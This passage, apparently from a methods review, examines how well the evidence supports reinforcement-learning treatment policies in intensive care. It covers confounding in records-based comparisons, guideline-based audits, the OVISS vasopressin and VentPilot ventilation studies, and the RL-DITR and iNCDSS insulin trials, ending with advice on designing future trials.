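Other studies report that patients did better when their care happened to match the policy. In a new hypothetical group of 200 patients, the choice of dose makes no difference. Of these patients, 100 are stable and have a 90% chance of survival, and 100 are unstable and have a 50% chance. Clinicians hold the dose for 80 of the stable patients and 20 of the unstable ones. The policy being tested holds it for everyone.

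| Care | Stable | Unstable | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched the policy | 80 | 20 | 82% |
| Differed from the policy | 20 | 80 | 58% |

Survival is 24 percentage points higher among patients whose care matched the policy, although the policy has no effect on survival and uses no information about the patient. If the records include each patient's stability, weighting can remove the difference. Clinicians held the dose with probability 0.80 for stable patients and 0.20 for unstable ones, so the weights are the inverses of these probabilities, 1.25 and 5. The stable and unstable groups then count as 100 patients each, and weighted survival is 70%. The same calculation gives 70% for the patients whose care differed from the policy. If the records don't include stability, no weighting can correct the comparison, a problem called hidden confounding.

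Researchers can check whether the weights work by comparing the weighted groups' recorded measurements, which should be about the same on average. Spear, Pope and Sebire (2026), in *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes*, applied this check to the usual sepsis design, with 25 doses and up to 18 steps. They concluded that either such studies are at high risk of bias or the check is too variable over long stays to be a reliable test of them. The check is common in medical statistics, but Spear and colleagues found no reinforcement learning study of sepsis or ventilation that had used it.

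### Testing responses against guidelines

Ren and Liao's audit directly tests whether a policy responds sensibly to a patient, which none of these methods do. It changes a patient's measurements and compares the policy's response with sepsis guidelines. Their imitation model failed the lactate test, but fitted Q-evaluation scored it slightly higher (65.3) than the model that combined imitation with outcome values (63.4).

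The audit has two more tests. In the first, Ren and Liao add random noise to creatinine, a measure of kidney function, and record how much the recommended doses change. Over five training runs, the imitating model's doses changed about twice as much as the other model's (0.060 against 0.032). When the models were applied to MIMIC-IV patients without retraining, the difference was much larger (0.062 against 0.003).

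In the other test, blood pressure fell either alone or along with a rise in heart rate and lactate, as happens in worsening shock. The combined model raised the vasopressor dose more steeply when all three changed. The imitating model responded almost identically in both cases, and it recommended less vasopressor for the sicker patients in MIMIC-IV.

The creatinine test is the weakest of the three, because failing kidneys are a good reason to change a patient's fluids. Changing one measurement while holding the others fixed can also create patients who could not exist. The tests are also easy to pass. A crude rule that raised the vasopressor dose as lactate and heart rate rose, and as blood pressure fell, would pass both the lactate and the blood pressure tests, even if its doses were poor. Ren and Liao therefore describe the audit as a necessary safety screen that cannot establish benefit.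 They tested only two models, one of which they designed. The audit is still valuable because it caught a dangerous pattern that had scored well on the usual measures.

### What a report on a hybrid policy should show

Rhee proposes a six-step checklist for clinical reinforcement learning. It requires fitted Q-evaluation, which none of three widely cited studies, including the AI Clinician, had reported. It also requires an effective sample size of at least 10% of the patients. The effective number of patients is more informative than the percentage, since 10% of the patients in the small example is only 20 people.

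Hybrid policies have more parts that can go wrong, and a reader needs to know which part produced the result. A report should therefore show:

- how the team built the time steps, what the policy could see at each decision, and how the team handled comfort care;
- how well the clinician model's probabilities match actual choices, especially for the sickest patients;
- results across a range of penalty weights, thresholds or minimum counts, how many policies the team tried, and confirmation that it chose among them without using the test patients;
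- the clinicians' actual average outcome, next to each method's estimate of it;
- estimates from at least two kinds of method, with intervals that include the uncertainty in the fitted models;
- the effective sample size on test patients, as a number of people, and the largest share of the weight that any one patient carries;
- the same estimates for a cloned policy, the most common treatment, no treatment, maximum doses and random doses;
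- results with the imitation term, the guideline and the deferral rule each removed in turn;
- how often the final recommendations break the written guideline, checked on actual doses rather than bins;
- how the policy's doses change as a patient gets sicker, and where they differ most from clinicians' doses;
- for a policy that defers, the share of cases it defers and separate results for the cases it decides;
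- how the result changes with a different reward, at another hospital, and under a stated amount of hidden confounding.

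## Evidence from clinicians, hospitals and patients

A study could report everything on this list and still leave the main question unanswered, because nobody has yet treated a patient on the policy's advice. Researchers can work toward an answer in stages, which the table lists from the weakest evidence to the strongest.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Records of patients whose care matched the policy | Whether matching care and good outcomes occur together | Whether the care caused the outcomes |
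| Expert review of past cases | Whether specialists find the advice reasonable | Whether patients would do better |
| Shadow use, in which the system runs on live data without affecting care | Whether it works on a real ward, and how often it disagrees with clinicians | Whether its disagreements are improvements |
| A trial with one group | Whether clinicians can use it without obvious harm | How the same patients would have done without it |
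| A randomized trial | Whether patients do better than under the comparison treatment | Whether the result holds elsewhere |

Most of the policies described so far have only the first kind of evidence, or estimates from records alone.

### When to add vasopressin

Clinicians usually treat septic shock first with the vasopressor norepinephrine and may then add another, vasopressin, which corresponds to the second drug in the small example. International guidelines suggest adding vasopressin when blood pressure stays too low despite low to moderate doses of norepinephrine, but no randomized trial has established the best time to add it.

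In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS), Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) looked for that moment in hospital records. They used the records of 3,608 patients from five California hospitals to develop a rule for deciding every hour whether to start vasopressin. About a quarter of these patients had received vasopressin, so it has much better data support than the second drug in the example. The reward combined survival with changes in blood pressure, lactate, SOFA score and norepinephrine dose.

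The team then applied the rule to 10,217 patients from 227 other US hospitals. The table gives medians for the moment when vasopressin started or would have started.

| | Clinicians | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Patients given vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Norepinephrine dose (µg/kg/min) | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Hours since shock began | 5 | 4 |
| SOFA score | 9 | 7 |
| Lactate (mmol/L) | 3.6 | 2.5 |

The rule keeps the guidelines' order of drugs but gives the second drug to nearly three times as many patients. The guidelines recommend looking at blood pressure, whereas the four inputs that most influenced the rule were the time since shock began, the SOFA score, the norepinephrine dose and lactate.

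Patients whose treatment matched the rule had lower odds of dying in hospital (adjusted odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91). About 41% of the external patients died. If the ratio applied to a whole stay and the treatment caused the difference, mortality would fall to about 36%, a very large effect for the timing of one drug. An earlier randomized trial of vasopressin, VASST, offers only weak support. A subgroup analysis suggested a benefit in less severe shock, but the evidence that the effect differed by severity was weak (P = 0.10).

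Kalimouttou and colleagues checked their result more thoroughly than most teams do, and several of the checks weaken it. The association between agreement with the rule and survival was no longer statistically significant with two-hour steps or with equal weights on every part of the reward. They calculated that a hidden factor linked to both by a ratio of about 1.46 could explain the whole result. The records didn't include the source of the infection or how soon clinicians dealt with it, and either could plausibly be such a factor.

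Another check used a rule that gives everyone vasopressin two hours after shock begins. The team expected no benefit from it and found none (odds ratio 1.10, interval 0.94 to 1.30). But this rule is fairly similar to the learned one, which gives vasopressin to 87% of patients, typically at four hours. If early vasopressin saves as many lives as the main result implies, this rule should probably have shown some benefit too. The choice of patients and the exact hour may matter a great deal, or the main result may reflect hidden confounding.

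Vasopressin can also improve three of the reward's five parts without making a patient more likely to survive. It raises blood pressure and lets clinicians reduce norepinephrine, and a lower norepinephrine dose can improve the SOFA score. The team estimated a gain in survival separately, but they used importance weighting, which can be unreliable over stays of up to 120 hourly steps. Even among the 2,362 patients who received vasopressin and for whom the rule also recommended it, the two starting times fell in the same hour for only 338. The team say that bedside use would first require randomized trials.

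### VentPilot

VentPilot recommends ventilator settings and is a full hybrid because it combines offline reinforcement learning with intensivists' preferences. Researchers from Seoul National University Hospital, the Mayo Clinic and two other institutions published it in the *Journal of Intensive Care* on October 1, 2026. They developed it with the records of 3,002 adults and tested it on 283 others in Seoul and 1,011 at the Mayo Clinic.

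Patients whose care more closely resembled VentPilot's advice had 5.0 more ventilator-free days in Seoul and 3.1 more at the Mayo Clinic, after weighting for recorded differences. Nonalgorithmic's *VentPilot's ventilator-free days were an association. What would make them a benefit?* (2026) notes that the larger figure comes from the smaller group, and that agreement may be more common among patients who were easier to manage. A policy that favors gentle settings would match the care of patients who were about to come off the ventilator anyway, which is the same problem as in the example of stable and unstable patients.

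VentPilot also scored higher than clinicians in fitted Q-evaluation, but those scores are in units of the study's reward, so they don't confirm the gain in days. Finding the association at a second hospital makes it less likely to be a quirk of Seoul's records, but at both hospitals the patients whose treatment matched the policy may have been easier to treat.

*Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning* used conservative Q-learning to train a policy for giving steroids, then tested it on a database from other hospitals. It related expected returns to survival with the same kind of lookup as Wu's sepsis study. That lookup has the same weakness no matter how many hospitals the patients come from.

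### What changes between hospitals

The same advice can change practice much more at one hospital than at another. In OVISS, the rule recommended vasopressin for 87% to 89% of patients in each external database. Clinicians had given it to about half of the patients in Boston, a quarter in a Pittsburgh hospital system and a fifth in a database covering 208 hospitals. They also started it at different norepinephrine doses, with a median of 0.14 in California and 0.6 in Pittsburgh. An average gain over clinicians therefore combines comparisons with several kinds of care.

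The inputs may also change. In the OVISS records, 1% of the Boston patients were on a ventilator when shock began, compared with 57% in Pittsburgh. Part of that gap may come from how the databases record ventilation, which the rule uses as an input. If so, the same patient could get different advice in the two cities because ventilation was recorded differently. Researchers can find faults like this by running a policy in shadow mode before anyone acts on its advice. The IntelliLung project plans to do this in hospitals in Germany, Italy, Poland and Spain, according to its poster *Intelligent Lung Support for Mechanically Ventilated Patients in the Intensive Care Unit*.

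### How RL-DITR chooses an insulin dose

Insulin dosing has the best evidence from patients. Glucose responds within hours and staff measure it several times a day, so a small trial can detect an effect on it. Wang, Liu and colleagues built RL-DITR from the records of 12,981 hospital patients in Shanghai, covering 119,941 days of treatment (*Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, 2023). They divided each day into seven steps: before and after each meal, and at bedtime.

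The system has two parts. The patient model summarizes a patient's history, then predicts how the patient's state and glucose will change after a given dose. The policy model chooses the doses. It trains on both the real records and simulated courses from the patient model, and it minimizes

loss = −Σ Rₜ × log π(recorded dose) − ε₁ × Σ R̂ₜ × log π(simulated dose) + ε₂ × (difference from the clinician's dose)

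R is the discounted reward that followed a recorded dose, and R̂ is the patient model's prediction of that reward for a dose the policy tried in simulation. The first term makes recorded doses more likely when good glucose readings followed them. The second does the same for simulated doses, and the third trains the policy to imitate clinicians. To stabilize training, the team replaced R with a learned estimate of future reward.

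Each blood sugar reading is given a reward between −1 and 1. Any reading below 3.9 mmol/L is given −1, the same as the most extreme high reading, so the reward strongly discourages low blood sugar. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, a reading one day later counts about half as much as an immediate one (0.9⁷ = 0.48).

To make a recommendation, the policy proposes sequences of doses for the next day, and the system keeps the ten with the highest predicted value at each step. This resembles best-of-N selection, with the patient model scoring the candidates. But the model's glucose predictions were off by 2.13 mmol/L on average, about a third of the width of the target range (3.9 to 10.0 mmol/L). The team could check these predictions only for doses that clinicians had given, and the search may select others.

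RL-DITR's doses were close to clinicians' doses, differing by an average of 1.10 units in the internal test and 1.20 in an external one. This small difference measures how well the model imitates clinicians, although Wang and colleagues present it as evidence that RL-DITR doses better than other models. They didn't report how a version without the outcome terms would have treated patients.

### Doctors, experts and the bedside

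The team next compared RL-DITR with 15 physicians on past cases. A panel of three endocrinologists set a reference dose for each of 226 insulin injections.

| Source of the dose | Average difference from the panel (units) |
|---|---|
| Physicians with 1–3 years of experience | 1.46 |
| Physicians with 4–7 years | 1.27 |
| RL-DITR | 1.18 |
| Physicians with 8–20 years | 0.95 |

The panel came from Zhongshan Hospital, which also supplied training records, so its members may have preferred a style of dosing that the model had learned there. Experts also reviewed cases from another hospital without knowing the source of each plan. They preferred RL-DITR's plan to the treating physician's 64.2% of the time, and 65.8% of the time when they repeated the review at least two weeks later. This is good evidence that specialists find the doses sensible, but it can't show that a dose that surprised them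 would have been wrong.

Three endocrinologists then reviewed 40 of the system's plans at the bedside. Their adoption rate was fairly low at first but reached 77.5% in a second review, after they had worked with the system for at least two weeks. The team attribute the increase to growing trust, which seems right, though trust can grow whether or not the advice is good.

### Sixteen patients without a control group

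Between June and October 2022, 16 patients with type 2 diabetes received insulin treatment guided by RL-DITR for up to five days. Their physicians checked its recommendations twice a day and adopted 90.2% of them.

| | First 24 hours | Last 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Mean glucose (mmol/L) | 11.1 | 8.6 |
| Time between 3.9 and 10.0 | 61.4% | 85.5% |
| Time above 10.0 | 37.5% | 13.6% |
| Time below 3.9 | 1.2% | 1.3% |

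Glucose improved considerably without a rise in low readings, and no patient had severe low blood sugar. But these patients were in the hospital to get their glucose under control. They ate standard meals, did no scheduled exercise and had staff adjusting their insulin every day, so they would probably have improved even without RL-DITR.

To decide how many patients to recruit, Wang and colleagues assumed that clinicians adjusting insulin in the usual way would lower mean glucose by 2.5 mmol/L. With RL-DITR, it fell by the same amount. The trial therefore shows that physicians can use the system on a specialist ward without obvious harm, but provides no evidence that it lowers glucose more than physicians would have done alone. Sixteen patients are also too few to rule out uncommon harms. If a serious reaction affected one patient in 20, there would be about a 44% chance that none of the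 16 would have one.

### Randomized trials of insulin advice

A larger trial from the same hospital did have a control group. Ying, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control*, randomly assigned 149 patients at three Shanghai hospitals. For five days, one group received insulin doses that a system called iNCDSS recommended and physicians confirmed. Senior endocrinologists with more than ten years of experience set the doses for the other group.

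Patients spent 76.4% of the time in the target glucose range with iNCDSS and 73.6% with the senior physicians. The estimated difference was 2.7 percentage points, or about 39 minutes a day (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 8.0). The system met the team's preset criterion for noninferiority, which was that the interval exclude a loss of 6 points or more. The interval includes zero, so the result doesn't show that the system is better. Glucose before breakfast was lower with iNCDSS (P = 0.04), but this was one of many secondary comparisons. Both groups spent about the same amount of time with low glucose.

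Matching senior specialists could still be valuable in a hospital that has none. The trial didn't test this, since both groups were on endocrinology wards.

It is also doubtful that the trial tested a hybrid policy. iNCDSS and RL-DITR share a hospital and several researchers, but the trial began recruiting in October 2021, a month before RL-DITR went into use there. Ying and colleagues describe iNCDSS as using "personalized algorithms" and give no reward or imitation term. iNCDSS may have learned only to predict suitable doses. If so, the trial supports computer advice on insulin in general but is not direct evidence about combining imitation with outcome rewards.

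In *A Randomized Clinical Trial for Meal Bolus Decision Using Learning-based Control* (2024), physicians who used a learning-based system to set mealtime insulin achieved glucose control that was noninferior to the best physician care. A review of randomized trials, *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, warns that the term "AI-assisted" covers systems ranging from dose advice to automated insulin delivery. A favorable average across such trials would therefore be weak evidence for any one way of training a policy.

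A further trial, Shanghai Zhongshan Hospital's *Artificial Intelligence-assisted Insulin System in Type 2 Diabetes in General Wards*, was recruiting in August 2025. The plan is to assign 140 patients to computer-assisted or physician dosing. General wards are a better place to look for a benefit than specialist wards because fewer of the physicians will be diabetes specialists. They may also be a harder test for the system, because RL-DITR's records excluded patients with acute illness or surgery and those taking steroids, which raise glucose. General wards have many such patients.

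None of these trials shows that a hybrid policy improves patients' outcomes. The trial of RL-DITR, the clearest example of a hybrid, had no control group, and the randomized insulin trials found noninferiority. The evidence from OVISS on vasopressin timing and from VentPilot on ventilation is retrospective.

### Advice has to be accepted and different

A recommendation changes care only if it differs from what the clinician was going to do and the clinician accepts it. Its average effect is therefore

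share of decisions where the advice differs × share of those where clinicians accept it × benefit of each change

Suppose that, in the small example, one system advises a slight dose increase whenever a clinician plans to hold the dose. Another advises a sharp increase whenever the clinician plans to hold the dose or raise it slightly. This table uses invented acceptance rates and the original survival estimates.

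| Advice | Patients affected | Extra survivors per 100 if always accepted | Acceptance | Extra survivors per 100 in practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slight increase | 50% | 2.5 | 80% | 2.0 |
| Sharp increase | 90% | 8.1 | 20% | 1.6 |

The cautious system helps more patients here, although its advice would bring less than a third of the benefit of the bolder system's if everyone followed it. The bolder system would help more patients if clinicians accepted about a quarter of its recommendations. Clinicians would accept every recommendation from a system that copied them perfectly, but those recommendations would not change treatment.

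This makes adoption rates hard to interpret. Physicians in Ying's trial adopted 752 of 760 recommendations. They may have found the advice excellent, planned nearly the same doses anyway, or stopped checking the advice. To distinguish the first two explanations, researchers would have to record the planned dose before showing the advice. To detect the third, they could include some deliberately poor recommendations in simulated cases and count how often physicians accept them.

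Rejections can also protect patients. In the example with warm and cold hands, a policy trained on the records advises raising everyone's dose. Survival stays at 0.722 if clinicians reject that advice whenever a patient's hands are cold, but falls to 0.639 if they always accept it. A hospital that pressed its staff to follow the system more often would harm patients here.

Clinicians' willingness to follow recommendations would be tested much harder with OVISS than it was with RL-DITR, because the OVISS rule would start a second vasopressor in more than half of all patients whose clinicians never used one. It is unknown how many clinicians would agree, and the retrospective odds ratio doesn't account for refusals.

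### What a trial should compare

Comparing a hybrid policy with usual care would show whether introducing it helps patients, but not why. Patients might benefit just because someone reviews their dose on time every day, which a much simpler system could also achieve. A trial needs two more comparisons to find out what the learning adds.

Wang and colleagues compared RL-DITR with a written dosing rule only on patient records. The rule, their standard method for long-acting insulin, lowers the dose by 2 units if fasting glucose is below 80 mg/dL (4.4 mmol/L) and raises it by 2, 4 or 6 units as glucose climbs above 110 mg/dL. If the rule did as well as RL-DITR on a ward, a hospital would have little reason to maintain a neural network.

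The other comparison is with a cloned policy that gives its advice through the same screen at the same times. Any difference would then come from the outcome rewards. That difference may well be small, since hybrids are designed to stay close to clinicians, and detecting a difference that small would require a large trial. If results varied as much as they did in Ying's trial, it would take about 600 patients per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 2.7 points in time in range.

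An improvement in survival is even harder to detect. In the small example, giving everyone a slight increase should raise survival from 0.735 to 0.75, and a trial would need about 13,300 patients per group to detect that. If clinicians accepted only half of the changes, the gain would halve and the trial would need about 54,000 per group. A smaller trial could measure days free of organ support as well as deaths, as long as the policy can't improve the measure just by changing a setting.

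Clinicians who see the advice for some patients may start to apply it to others, which would shrink the difference between the groups. Randomizing whole wards, or switching each ward from usual care to the system at a random date, reduces this problem but requires more patients. The team should also freeze the software version before the trial and follow patients for longer than the five days used in both Shanghai trials.
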